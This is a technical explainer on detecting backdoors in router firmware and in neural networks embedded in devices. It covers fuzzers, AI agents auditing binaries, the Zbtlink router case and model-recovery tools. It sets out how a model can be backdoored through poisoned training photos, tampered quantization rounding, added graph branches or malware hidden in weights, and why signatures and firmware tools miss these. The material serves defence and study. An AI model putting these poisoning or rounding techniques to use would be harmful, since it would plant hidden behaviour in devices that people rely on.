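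HumIDIFy (2017) looks for programs that do something unexpected for the kind of service they provide. A trained classifier first identifies the service, and the tool then compares the program's abilities with an expert-written profile of that service. For example, a web server may read and write files but has no obvious need for UDP, a simple way of sending data that web servers traditionally don't use. HumIDIFy would miss a web server with a secret password, because it fits the profile. An attacker with access to the classifier's training examples might also poison it, as with the malware detectors that Severi and colleagues studied.

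Of the four, only Stringer was still both available and working when Kokkonis and colleagues wanted to compare them with their own tool.

### ROSA and the missing crash

ROSA lets a fuzzer detect backdoors that don't crash the program. It relies on the idea that similar inputs should have similar effects. Kokkonis and colleagues illustrate this with sudo, a Linux program that runs a command as another user after checking a password. Every wrong password should produce an error message. If one wrong password makes sudo run the command, something is probably wrong.

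To compare effects, ROSA records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or starting another program. A program can do almost nothing outside its own memory without them. Deciding which inputs are similar enough to compare is harder. A person could fuzz sudo with wrong passwords, but most programs have too many kinds of input to list by hand.

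ROSA estimates similarity from the route an input takes through the code. It first fuzzes the program briefly and stores a set of representative inputs, each of which takes a different combination of jumps between blocks of code. It then fuzzes for much longer. For each new input x, it finds the stored input r whose combination of jumps is closest, and compares the two:

r = the stored input with the smallest d(e(x), e(r))

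report x if d(s(x), s(r)) > 0

Here e lists the jumps an input caused, s lists the types of system call it caused, and d counts the entries in which two lists differ. Suppose a new input takes jumps 1, 2, 3 and 4. One stored input takes jumps 1 and 3, a distance of two, and another takes only jump 2, a distance of three, so ROSA picks the first. If the new input made the program open and read files, while the stored one only made it open a file, ROSA reports the extra read.

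This works only if the fuzzer hits the trigger. Guessing a nine-byte password all at once could take up to 256⁹ attempts, about 5 × 10²¹. Modern fuzzers can split the password comparison into single bytes and detect when each one matches, which ideally cuts the search to 9 × 256 = 2,304 attempts. Cryptography removes this advantage. Kokkonis and colleagues left out the backdoor discovered in the compression software xz in 2024 because it opens only for a message signed with the attacker's private key.

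The tests of ROSA covered 17 backdoors. Seven were authentic, including four from routers, and a colleague who hadn't helped develop the tool planted most of the others. ROSA ran ten times on each backdoor, for eight hours per run, plus ten more times on a Belkin router's web server with different starting inputs. The table gives some of the results alongside Stringer's.

| Program with the backdoor | Successful ROSA runs | Average time | Inputs to check by hand | Found by Stringer | Strings to check by hand |
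|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linksys router service | 10 of 10 | 1.5 minutes | 1 | No | 0 |
| D-Link router web server | 10 of 10 | 15 minutes | 9 | No | 113 |
| ProFTPD file server | 6 of 10 | 3 h 38 min | 8 | Yes | 314 |
| SQLite database | 10 of 10 | 1 h 3 min | 26 | No | 226 |
| Belkin, standard starting inputs | 0 of 10 | – | 4 | No | 0 |
| Belkin, inputs aimed at web addresses | 7 of 10 | 3 h 49 min | 5 | No | 0 |

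ROSA found each of the 17 backdoors at least once, taking an hour and a half on average when it succeeded. It found the Belkin backdoor only when the researchers gave the fuzzer starting inputs aimed at the part of the program that reads web addresses, where the trigger was. Of 180 runs, 156 succeeded. In the other 24, the fuzzer never produced the trigger, but whenever it did produce one, ROSA's comparison detected the backdoor.

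An analyst had to check about seven suspicious inputs per program on average, at roughly two minutes each. In ProFTPD, the extra system calls switched the program to the root account, which has full privileges, and started a command shell. A file server has no reason to do either in response to a help request. Stringer found four of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 strings to check, 44 times as many. Kokkonis and colleagues describe this as 44 times more false positives, although the ratio actually compares items that an analyst must inspect. The difference in effort is probably even larger, because checking a string means reverse-engineering the code around it. But Stringer was almost 2,000 times faster, so running it first adds very little time.

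These results may not fully carry over to firmware. The researchers chose the length of ROSA's first stage, one minute, by trying different lengths on the same 17 backdoors. This may make the result look slightly better than it is, though ROSA succeeded in 72% of runs even with the worst setting. More importantly, ROSA only works on Linux programs for the x86 processors found in PCs, so the researchers had to port samples written for other devices. They couldn't port two backdoors from surveillance recorders because libraries and hardware were missing. ROSA also compares only the types of system calls, so in principle it can miss a backdoor that makes the same types of calls as normal use but with different contents.

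### AI agents with a decompiler

Language models can now do some of the code reading that fuzzing avoids. For BinaryAudit, Grabowski and colleagues gave agents compiled programs without source code, along with Ghidra, the free tool Radare2 and a few standard utilities. The programs were three network servers written in C, including lighttpd, and a load balancer written in Rust. In most detection tasks, the agent had to say whether a program had a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function containing it. The backdoors were simple enough that a skilled analyst should find them fairly easily.

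In February 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the detection tasks. Across the models, agents reported a backdoor or other problem in 28% of their attempts on clean programs. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro reported that a setting for how long to keep data would run any command an attacker typed into it, but the source code just reads the setting as a number.

Claude Opus 4.6 missed a backdoor in dnsmasq, a program that many routers use to assign network addresses. The researchers had added seven lines of code that ran a command contained in an incoming network message. The model found the text "/bin/sh", traced it to the right function and saw the instruction that started a shell. It then concluded that this was probably dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running scripts, and went on to other functions without checking where the command came from. Claude Opus 4.5 had made that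 check in the lighttpd task and confirmed the backdoor there.

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's results page, later listed 33 tasks and 26 models, including some newer ones. The top score was still 49%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was among the models that reached it, with a false positive rate of 17%. GPT-5.2 Codex at its highest effort setting scored 46% with no false positives. That looks like the better tradeoff, but the benchmark is small, so it can't have tested the model on many clean programs. GPT-5.4 scored only 18% even at its highest setting. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do much better.

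The false positive rate matters most when an agent searches a whole image. Suppose an image contains 200 programs, one with a backdoor. If Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview performed as it did on the benchmark, it would wrongly flag about 34 of the 199 clean programs and have a roughly even chance of finding the real backdoor. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical malware detector needs a false positive rate below 0.001%. Until agents reach that rate, they are more useful for suggesting places to look, with a person checking each claim against the code.

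### The Zbtlink routers

A case from August 2026 needed none of these newer tools. Jacob Baines, chief technology officer of the security company VulnCheck, had bought a router made by the Chinese firm Zbtlink. He explains in *ENDLESSDOORS Is Phoning Home. Pick Up* that two entries in the router's list of running processes looked odd. Linux names some of its kernel threads "kworker" and shows them in square brackets. These two entries had the same name but no brackets, and they took up memory as ordinary programs do. Somebody had evidently chosen the name to make them blend in. Baines adds that they are easy to find once one knows they are there.

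A recording of network traffic showed the router looking up the address of an unfamiliar server. The lookups came from a modified version of a small remote-control tool published in 2015. The program connected to the server and ran whatever commands came back, as root and without checking who had sent them. VulnCheck's *ENDLESSDOORS* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-66747 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, says the program tried to contact the server about every 35 seconds. Because the router opened the connection, a firewall that blocked incoming traffic gave no protection. Fuzzing the router's web server would probably have missed the backdoor, because the commands arrived through a separate program.

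To confirm the finding, VulnCheck's researchers set up their own server in place of the real one and waited for their router to connect. When it did, they obtained a root shell. The test showed that the suspicious code did run and wasn't just an unused leftover, and that anyone able to intercept the connection could take over a router, whatever the maker had intended.

Baines then checked the images on Zbtlink's download page and found the program in 21 of them, covering 20 models. His published fingerprints show only six distinct versions of the file, one of which appears in nine images, so after the first discovery, finding the rest was mostly a matter of matching. He also published a search rule that identifies the program by strings such as the name of its settings file. Such strings are often much more useful for recognising a known backdoor than for discovering a new one.

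Zbtlink disputed VulnCheck's interpretation. According to TechRadar's *Another top router maker accused of firmware having backdoors*, the company told *The Register* that the feature was for after-sales maintenance and was generally kept only on sample units. The journalist Vicens reported a statement on Zbtlink's website saying that staff used the tool only when a customer asked for help, and never for unauthorised access. Zbtlink withdrew the affected firmware from its download page, citing "security vulnerabilities", and promised corrected versions.

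The sample-unit explanation is hard to reconcile with 21 images on a public download page. Baines later reported finding no way for a customer to request or authorise access. DW's *Router's 'backdoor' to China raises cybersecurity concerns* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had used the feature against customers. Experts disagreed over whether it was deliberate, a maintenance feature left in by mistake or the work of someone else in the supply chain. VulnCheck's own catalogue classes it as embedded malicious code. Under Thomas and Francillon's definition, a deliberate maintenance tool would still be a backdoor if it gave privileged access that the owner didn't expect.

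The uncertainty about who planted the program also affects whether VulnCheck should have warned Zbtlink before publishing. Baines argued that advance notice exists to let a company fix a mistake, and that here it would only have alerted whoever ran the servers. This argument makes sense if Zbtlink planted the program. But if an outsider planted it, a private warning might have let the company prepare clean firmware before the public learned how to take over the routers.

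Later that month, Baines's *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain* described two more hidden programs in an older router from the same manufacturer, which a New York company sold under its own brand. One waited silently for commands from the internet. A traffic recording might never have revealed it, but analysts could read the firewall rule that let anyone reach it. The other called a server, like the program in the newer routers, and also held a backup web address that its programmer had split into fragments such as "indmy" and "ipadd", apparently to defeat string searches. The program used the backup address only when no main server was configured. This router had one configured, so a traffic recording would not have revealed the address, and the researchers found it in the program itself. Nobody owned the address, so VulnCheck registered it, and 392 devices soon contacted it, all but two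 of them in China.

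## Why firmware analysis misses a learned backdoor

The hidden programs in the Zbtlink routers left plenty for an analyst to find, including misleading process names, a firewall rule and the pieces of a web address. The door camera has nothing comparable. Its learned backdoor consists of numbers in a model file, and the programs around that file are exactly the ones the maker wrote. The argument that firmware tools will miss it goes as follows:

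1. Firmware tools report strings, comparisons, code paths, signatures of known malware, and outside effects such as system calls.
2. A plain feed-forward network, in which data passes once through a fixed series of layers, runs the same instructions on every input.
3. The response to the trigger lies in the values of the weights, usually many of them, and no string or comparison corresponds to it.
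4. When the model gives the attacker's label, the application does what it would do if the label were correct.
5. The tools therefore have nothing to report.

### What the tools look for

Thomas and Francillon formally define what it means to find a backdoor. The analyst reconstructs the program as a set of states and transitions, and has found the backdoor once the reconstruction contains the trigger, the payload and the step from one to the other. This definition suits the backdoors that people have found in devices. In all eleven that Thomas and Francillon break down, an analyst can point to the trigger in the code. Eight compare the input with a fixed string, which in one D-Link router contained the word "backdoor" spelled backwards. The other three respond to a packet format, a cookie value or a page request.

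HumIDIFy can be useful without finding a backdoor's trigger, because it looks for functions that a program has no reason to contain. Such a tool might find a payload made of strange code. The payload of the camera's backdoor is instead a change in the network's output, and a face recogniser's output is supposed to change from one face to another.

A file fingerprint helps only after somebody has used other means to identify a poisoned model. It will then find exact copies in other firmware images, just as Baines's fingerprints found the Zbtlink program. Retraining the model, or converting it again with different settings, changes the file, so the fingerprint no longer matches.

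### The same instructions for every frame

An analyst can read both branches of a password check without typing the password, but the inference runtime has no branch for the patch. To run a layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, it does 100,000 multiplications, whether the frame shows a resident, a stranger or an empty porch.

The missing branch also defeats fuzzing. A fuzzer can guess a long password byte by byte because each correct byte reaches new code, but a frame with half of the patch reaches no more code than a frame with none. The fuzzer would have to produce a working patch by chance. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels, with one byte for each of three colours, has 256¹²⁰⁰ possible versions. Many would work, since the network tolerates small differences, but code coverage doesn't show whether the fuzzer is getting closer to one. A search can use the model's scores to measure that, but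 it then tests the model rather than the firmware's code.

In some real networks, the processor takes different paths for different frames. The non-linear function φ in each layer is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and some compilers turn this into a conditional jump. But almost any photograph produces both positive and negative numbers, so a list of the jumps that occurred would look the same with and without the patch.

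Other networks branch in larger ways. Some stop early when an intermediate layer already produces a high-confidence answer, and some send each input to one of several sub-networks. A face detector may loop once for every face it finds. In networks like these, the patch could well change the path, but so could a new face or a change in the light. The argument still holds as long as no path is reserved for the trigger. Training could in principle dedicate a sub-network to the trigger, and an analyst who found a path that no ordinary photograph took would have good reason to investigate it.

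### A trigger made of numbers

Poisoning affects the weights differently in different networks, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA. The changes may be concentrated in particular layers or neurons in a network with few layers, but in a deep network they can be subtler and spread across many layers. A backdoor also blends in more easily when a network has far more weights than its task requires.

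Spreading a backdoor across many weights makes it harder to isolate, but firmware tools would also miss a concentrated one. In the toy classifier, the whole backdoor was a single weight, v. An analyst looking at the classifier's constants would find a 6 where a clean model has a 0, but nothing to show that this number is connected to a patch. Weight analysis, which looks for signs of a backdoor in the weights, can sometimes do better, but it too tests the model rather than the firmware.

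### When the door opens

A learned backdoor eventually has an outside effect. When a stranger has the patch, the camera's application makes a system call to unlock the door, which it would not do for a stranger without the patch. A tool that compares system calls, as ROSA does, might therefore seem able to catch the backdoor.

ROSA's result depends on which inputs it compares. The tool, which Kokkonis and colleagues explicitly limit to backdoors in code, compares each new input with the stored input that took the most similar path through the program. A stranger holding the patch makes the application take its unlocking branch, so the closest match is a photograph of a real resident. Both cause the same system calls, so ROSA reports nothing. If the stored photographs included no residents, ROSA would match the stranger with other strangers and report the extra call. But it would report a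 real resident for the same reason, and the analyst would conclude that the camera was working correctly.

Code backdoors can also end in a legitimate state. Thomas and Francillon describe a program that accepts either a valid password or a secret one and logs the user in the same way. An analyst can still find the comparison with the secret password in that program. In the camera, the only sign of a problem is a label that doesn't match the person at the door, and a record of system calls doesn't show who that person was.

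### Two cameras with different weights

Suppose an analyst receives two firmware images for the door camera. They contain the same bootloader, kernel, libraries and application, and their models have the same layers in the same order. Only the weights differ. The maker trained one model on clean photographs and the other on a set that included the supplier's poisoned ones, and the analyst doesn't know which is which.

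A tool that examines only code must give the same result for both firmware images. Over many such pairs, its detection rate would equal its false positive rate, so its reports would not help identify which model had the backdoor. Running both cameras on ordinary photographs would hardly help either, because the two models have nearly the same accuracy on clean inputs.

The analyst could quickly compare the images byte by byte and find that the model files differ, probably in almost every weight. But two clean models would also differ if their training had started from different random weights, so the comparison doesn't show which model is backdoored. For closed programs, Thomas and Francillon suggest comparing successive versions and asking whether the developer had a legitimate reason for each change. For a model, retraining is always a possible innocent explanation.

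If an analyst knows that a model began as a copy of a clean one, any differences between the two must come from later training. Reese and colleagues report that having a known source model made detection significantly easier, because an investigator could probe those differences for odd behaviour. A maker that adapted a published model may be able to make this comparison, but someone who has only a downloaded firmware image usually can't.

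Detection also has a theoretical limit. In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) cite a result by Goldwasser and colleagues that an attacker can edit weights so that no practical computation can distinguish them from clean ones. The result concerns specially constructed edits, so it doesn't imply that every test of an ordinary poisoned model will fail.

### Backdoors in the network's graph

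A model file usually describes the network's weights and its graph, which is the list of operations and the connections between them. An attacker who can change the graph can add a branch that detects a pattern and overrides the normal result. The attacker designs this branch directly rather than through training, and an analyst may be able to see it. Childress and colleagues list the usual signs as extra layers that switch parts of the network on or off, connections that run straight from input to output, and custom operations that were not in the original design.

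Researchers disagree about how easily reviewers spot these signs. Reese and colleagues consider the check relatively straightforward, since most models follow well-known published designs and any departure would need a justification. They left graph-level backdoors out of their programme partly for this reason. Childress and colleagues warn that inspection often misses logic that an attacker has disguised or built into normal layers, and they cite a study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added sub-network. Both views could be right, because comparing a graph with a published design is largely mechanical, while a reviewer without a reference has to judge every unusual connection. A camera maker that designs its own networks would therefore benefit from keeping a record of the intended graph.

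An attacker can also add the branch through the compiler or conversion tool that prepares the model for the device. Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, a research attack that does this and leaves the source code clean. They say nobody can detect its trigger without reverse-engineering the compiled machine code. Firmware analysts do that work, so they have a better chance of finding this backdoor than someone who tests only the reference model.

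Evidence of graph-level backdoors outside the laboratory is weak. A scanner from the security company Protect AI flagged suspicious branches in public models. Childress and colleagues call the findings "confirmed" in one passage and only suspicious in another. The more cautious description seems right, because they also note that no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger the branches.

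Whether retraining removes a backdoor depends on the kind of backdoor. In another experiment that the survey cites, Langford and colleagues reset all the weights and retrained on clean data. The graph-level backdoor still had an attack success rate of 96.2%, while the rate for an ordinary poisoned model fell below 2%.

A model with a normal graph can still have a backdoor in its weights. Qi and colleagues, also cited in the survey, built a hidden sub-network inside a trained image classifier by overwriting a few of its filters, which are small groups of weights. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than 2%. Because they replaced existing weights, a check for added operations would presumably have found nothing.

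### Malware stored in the weights

In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) used weights for another purpose, to carry ordinary malware past antivirus scanners. They overwrote part of a 178 MB image classifier with the bytes of malicious programs and then retrained the rest. The model could hold 36.9 MB of malware while losing no more than 1% accuracy. They uploaded some of the altered models to VirusTotal, which scanned them with 58 antivirus engines, and none raised an alarm. At least 32 engines had recognised each of the malware samples from the main experiments in its original form.

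Malware hidden in a model's weights does nothing by itself, because the inference runtime treats the malware's bytes as weights and multiplies by them. A separate program on the device has to read the model, reassemble the malware and run it. Because that program is code, firmware analysis could look for it. An analyst could search for a program other than the runtime that opens the model file, or for one that writes a new executable and starts it. A learned backdoor needs no such program, because the runtime's normal multiplications produce the attacker's label.

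Hidden malware is also fragile, since it stops working if its bytes change. Wang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning or compressing the model can break the malware. Converting the door camera's model to 8-bit integers would probably do the same, unless the attacker inserted the malware afterwards.

### What a valid signature proves

Makers often protect firmware with hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's bytes. With a good hash function, changing a single byte gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly make another file with the same one. To sign a firmware image, the maker combines its hash with a private key. The device checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to create signatures.

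Secure boot performs this check when the device starts. Code fixed in the chip checks the bootloader, the bootloader checks the kernel, and in some designs the kernel checks the file system. If a check fails, the device normally stops booting.

A valid signature proves that someone with the maker's private key approved these exact bytes and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show how the maker obtained them. If the supplier's photographs poisoned the model before the maker signed the image, the signature covers the backdoor too, and secure boot protects the poisoned model from alteration.

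| What the attacker does | Does the signature check fail? |
|---|---|
| Poisons the photographs before training | No |
| Swaps the model before the maker signs the image | No |
| Tampers with the conversion tool before signing | No |
| Changes the model in a signed image | Yes, if the signature covers the model |
| Changes the model on a camera already in use | Yes, if secure boot checks the model |

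The conditions in the last two rows matter because some devices keep the model in a separate region of memory so that the maker can update it more easily. A check that stops at the kernel would accept any model stored in that region.

Hashes can also help before signing. Wang and colleagues recommend downloading models from a trusted platform and checking their integrity to confirm that the file is the one the publisher released. Within the company, a hash of the reference model can reveal whether someone swapped it between testing and conversion. The hash can't confirm that the deployed model came from that reference model, because quantization changes the bytes even without tampering. To check that, the maker would have to repeat the conversion with a trusted tool and compare the results. Childress and colleagues say that developers rarely recheck the deployed model against the one they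 validated.

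## How a model gets into a firmware image and how it is recovered

When a camera's maker converts a trained network to run on the device, the converted model can behave differently from the reference model that the maker tested. A dishonest contractor, or someone who tampers with the conversion tool, can exploit this step. An investigator who has only the firmware image must find the model in it and undo as much of the conversion as possible before testing the model.

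### From training to the image

Developers usually train a network in a framework such as PyTorch, then export its graph and weights to a file, often in the ONNX format. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes how a compiler prepares the network for a particular processor. The compiler first simplifies the graph, for example by merging a layer with the non-linear function that follows it. It then generates machine code for each remaining operation, usually as a separate function.

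*DnD* (Wu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of putting a neural network on a device. The first, used in the door camera, is a model file plus a runtime library with a ready-made routine for each operation. In the second, a compiler such as Glow or TVM builds the whole network into a program, with code specialised for the dimensions of each layer, and the application calls the network like any other function. Compiling the network saves the memory and time that a general runtime needs, so it suits microcontrollers. The chip maker NXP, for example, includes a version of Glow in its development kit.

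The maker then either copies the model file into the image's file system or links the compiled network into the device's single binary, and signs the result.

### What quantization does to a weight

To store a weight w as an integer q, the conversion tool chooses a scale s and an offset z:

q = round(w/s) + z

When the device runs the network, q stands for the weight s × (q − z). If s is 0.02 and z is 0, the device can represent weights from −2.56 to 2.54 in steps of 0.02, because an 8-bit integer holds values from −128 to 127. The tool clips weights outside that range.

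| Original weight | w/s | q | Weight on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.049 | 2.45 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.051 | 2.55 | 3 | 0.06 |

The two weights differed by 0.002 before quantization and differ by 0.02 afterwards, ten times as much.

Errors like these usually do little harm because they partly cancel. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 weights, each multiplied by an input of 1. Rounding moves each weight by up to 0.01, and by 0.005 on average. If the directions are random, the total error is typically about 0.18. If all the errors were in the same direction, the total would be about 5, which could easily change the network's answer.

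### Backdoors that quantization switches on

With the same scale, every weight between 0.05 and 0.07 becomes 0.06, so a vast number of reference models round to the same deployed model, and some of them may behave differently from it. An attacker who controls the training can look for a reference model that labels strangers correctly even when they hold the patch, but whose rounded version labels them "resident". The maker could then test the reference model with the exact patch and find nothing wrong, even though the backdoor is active in the camera.

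Researchers had built such backdoors before Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*. The earlier attacks trained a network to answer correctly on ordinary inputs, to answer correctly on triggered inputs before quantization, and to give the attacker's answer on triggered inputs after quantization. The attacker must control the training program to do this. A contractor who trained the whole model would have that control, but the camera's photograph supplier does not.

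Dormant backdoors are fragile because the attacker has to predict how the maker will quantize the model. If the maker chose a scale of 0.021 instead of 0.02, the weights 0.049 and 0.051 would both become 0.042. According to Chen and colleagues, defenders have stopped such attacks by changing the quantization algorithm. The attack can also reduce accuracy. When Chen and colleagues tested an earlier attack with 4-bit weights, it succeeded 99.60% of the time, but clean accuracy fell from 93.68% to 86.75%, which a maker would probably notice.

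### Tampering with the rounding

Chen and colleagues put their attack in the quantization tool. The reference model is clean, and the attacker needs no part in its training. Malicious code in the tool controls whether each weight is rounded up or down to a neighbouring integer, so a weight of 0.049 could be stored as the integer that represents 0.06 instead of the one that represents 0.04. A maker might get such a tool from a fake software package with a familiar name, or send its model to a conversion service where a dishonest employee has changed the code.

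Quantization tools commonly take calibration data, a small set of unlabelled examples used to measure the range of values inside the network. The malicious code uses the same examples, 512 or 1,024 images in these experiments. It adjusts a patch to suit the model, then estimates for each weight which direction of rounding would help the backdoor and which would preserve accuracy. Where the two conflict, it rounds only a small share of the weights to help the backdoor and the rest to preserve accuracy.

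The researchers tried this on nine combinations of image classifier and data set. ResNet-18 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, and ViT is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The table shows some of the results.

| Classifier and number of classes | Bits per weight | Clean accuracy, ordinary rounding | Clean accuracy, tampered rounding | Attack success rate |
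|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 | 4 | 91.60% | 91.37% | 87.77% |
| ResNet-18, 10 | 8 | 92.10% | 88.94% | 35.10% |
| ResNet-18, 200 | 8 | 53.40% | 20.48% | 95.25% |
| VGG-16, 100 | 4 | 64.08% | 63.22% | 100.00% |
| VGG-16, 100 | 8 | 65.41% | 65.02% | 83.61% |
| ViT, 10 | 8 | 97.53% | 97.21% | 99.22% |

At 4 bits, six of the nine combinations had a success rate above 90%. The convolutional networks were harder to attack at 8 bits, the precision the door camera uses. For ResNet-18, the attack either worked poorly or badly damaged the model's accuracy. A 4-bit integer has 16 values and an 8-bit one has 256, so over the same range the 4-bit steps are 17 times as large. A wrongly rounded weight therefore changes much more at 4 bits. ViT was vulnerable at both precisions, so a maker can't rely on 8-bit weights for protection.

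The attack needs both the rounding and a patch that the code has adjusted to the model. On the ten-class task at 4 bits, ResNet-18 gave the attacker's label for only 3.27% of images with an unadjusted patch, and the adjusted patch fooled the reference model only 2.11% of the time. The result is as hard to see in the weights as a learned backdoor, though training didn't put it there.

Chen and colleagues tried five detection methods, three of which did poorly. Neural Cleanse, a form of trigger inversion, did best. It flagged seven of the nine image classifiers, but none after the researchers changed how the attack generated its patch. UMD, a second inversion method, caught four of the nine and also did worse against the changed attack.

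A maker that still has the reference model can check the rounding by comparing the weights before and after conversion, as Chen and colleagues suggest. Rounding to the nearest integer moves an unclipped weight by at most half a step, which is 0.01 in the example, so the comparison would reveal a change of 0.011 from 0.049 to 0.06. However, some legitimate tools also round certain weights to the farther integer because this can preserve accuracy. In that case, the maker would need to look for a suspicious pattern or repeat the conversion with a trusted copy of the tool. The comparison wouldn't reveal a dormant backdoor, because every weight in that attack goes to the nearest integer.

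The maker therefore has to test the exact version of the model that it ships, because a test of the reference model alone would miss both attacks. If a cheaper camera uses a 4-bit version of the same network, the maker has to test that version separately. It also has to retest any model that it converts again with new settings.

### Finding the model in an image

An investigator who has unpacked the door camera's firmware would start by looking for the model file. Its name or extension may identify it, and some formats contain a recognisable marker. Files for TensorFlow Lite, a widely used runtime for small devices, have the letters "TFL3" near the beginning. If the maker has renamed the file or wrapped it in its own format, the investigator can look for the runtime library instead. These libraries often contain the names of operations and related error messages, which a string search can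 find. The investigator can then trace which file the application passes to the library.

A single-binary image may have no separate model file, but Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* that large blocks of weights should stand out because the rest of the firmware tends to be small. They also note that floating-point weights mostly lie between −1 and 1. The bytes that encode their magnitude therefore take only a few values, which repeat at regular intervals. Quantized weights lack this pattern, but they often cluster around zero, whereas compressed or encrypted data uses all byte values about equally.

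To rebuild a model from a block of numbers, the investigator needs to know which operation uses each number, in what order the operations run, and the scale and offset for each set of weights. A standard model file contains all of this. Wu and colleagues consider recovery from such files easy enough that they built their tool only for compiled networks.

### Decompiling a compiled network

An ordinary decompiler such as Ghidra turns a compiled network into long loops of arithmetic, but its output doesn't show an analyst that one loop is a convolution with 16 filters and the next is an addition. Two research tools from 2022 recover the network itself.

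DnD, a tool by Wu and colleagues, works out the formula that each loop computes by running the code with symbols in place of numbers, as Firmalice does for login checks. A layer may repeat its loop millions of times, but each pass does the same calculation on different data, so DnD needs to follow only one. It compares the formula with a library of known operations, then reads the dimensions and weights from the binary and writes out an ONNX file. Because it compares formulas rather than instructions, it can handle code built by different compilers for different processors.

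The researchers tested DnD on three networks, two compilers and three instruction sets, including two that are common in phones and microcontrollers. When they recompiled the recovered networks, the new programs classified every sample as the originals had. Wu and colleagues' code repository includes two example networks for an NXP microcontroller board, one for reading handwritten digits and one for sorting small photographs. These are standard research tasks, so they show that the method works on such hardware but not how often it would work on commercial products.

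BTD, a tool by Liu and colleagues, first uses a trained classifier to predict which operation each function performs. It then runs the program on any valid input, even a meaningless image, and records how data passes between functions to determine the order of the operations. Finally, it analyses the recorded run to work out the dimensions and locate the weights.

BTD processed 65 compiled networks in 60 hours. One was a large image classifier with over 100 million weights and biases. BTD correctly recovered all of them from the version compiled with Glow and more than 99.9% from the version compiled with TVM. Almost all the rebuilt networks behaved identically to the originals. But BTD works only on programs for the x86 processors found in PCs, which limits its use for firmware.

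Neither tool handles deliberately obscured code. An operation that matches nothing in DnD's library would also need manual analysis, which might be worthwhile anyway because attackers can hide a backdoor in a custom operation.

### Rebuilding something testable

Many detection methods need gradients, and a quantized network doesn't provide useful ones. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) compares the network's output to a staircase. A small change in the input usually leaves the output on the same step, where the gradient is zero, and at the edge of a step the gradient is undefined.

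The investigator can work around this by building a floating-point copy of the deployed model. The copy must use the rounded weights, 0.04 and 0.06 in the example. Restoring 0.049 and 0.051 would recreate the reference model and could switch off the backdoor the investigator is looking for. The device also rounds the values that pass between layers, so the investigator should check the copy against the device on many inputs.

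*NeuroDeX* (2025) presents a newer decompiler that can automatically convert integer weights back to floating-point ones. It learns the new weights from a small amount of training data, and the resulting models behave much like the originals. This helps with general analysis, but learning from ordinary examples might weaken or remove the response to a trigger. For a backdoor test, calculating the weights directly from the stored integers seems safer where the scale is known.

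### How often recovery works

The best collection of success rates is in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a 2026 review by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues. The table shows the most relevant results.

| Task | Material | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Extract models from app packages | More than 200,000 Android apps | 48.81% of all models, 33.83% of unique ones |
| Extract a model and make it run outside its app | 1,511 popular mobile apps | 82.73% |
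| Convert a TensorFlow Lite model into a PyTorch version | 244 models in real use | 92.6% |
| Recover a network compiled with TVM | 18 common models | 99% |

Most of these figures come from phone apps, and none comes from microcontroller firmware. Apps come in a standard package that anyone can download, and they usually run on an ordinary phone the researcher controls. Firmware may have an unusual format and depend on hardware the investigator can't easily replace, so these rates are probably too optimistic for firmware. The 99% figure is more relevant to compiled firmware, but it covers only 18 well-known networks.

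The rates also measure different things, so they can't be multiplied to give an overall chance of success. DeMistify, the tool behind the second row, did well partly because it reused the app's own code. An app has to decrypt its model before using it, so encryption did not prevent reuse.

### When the model can't be read out

An investigator may be able to copy an encrypted model, like encrypted firmware, from the memory of a running device. This is harder on a microcontroller with read-out protection, a hardware setting that blocks copying of the chip's permanent memory through its debugging connection.

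Some devices run part of the network in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the normal operating system can't read. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe one design, TSQP, that keeps certain quantization scales there. An investigator could still read the integers 2 and 3 but, without the scale, couldn't tell whether they stood for 0.04 and 0.06 or for 0.4 and 0.6. Other designs put a deliberately weakened network in ordinary memory and correct its results inside the protected area. An investigator who extracted only the visible part would be testing a network that the device never uses on its own.

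Makers use these protections to stop competitors from stealing their models, but they hinder independent safety checks just as much.

Specialised AI chips are another obstacle. Wu and colleagues excluded them because their instruction sets vary widely and general-purpose disassemblers don't support them. An analyst may therefore be able to read the bytes of a model file precompiled for an undocumented chip but not interpret them. Many such chips run only quantized networks, so the deployed model may not run anywhere else.

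The investigator can still send inputs to the device and record its outputs. Huckelberry and colleagues replaced the image sensor with a microcontroller that sent images to the device and read the predicted label from an output pin. They used the predictions for 50,000 images to train substitute networks, which matched 82% to 84% of the original networks' predictions. The replaced sensor delivers at most 30 frames a second, so collecting that many predictions would take at least 28 minutes.

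A rough substitute is good enough for finding adversarial examples, which was the aim of that work, but it is much less useful for finding a backdoor. If none of the 50,000 images contains the door camera's patch, the model's answers contain no information about it, and the substitute will learn to recognise residents without learning the backdoor. Direct access to the device is still valuable because the investigator can try suspected patches on the real model.

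Power consumption and electromagnetic emissions can also reveal a network's design or weights, as Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models*. Measuring them requires physical access and specialist equipment. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that such methods often fail on real apps even when they work in the laboratory.

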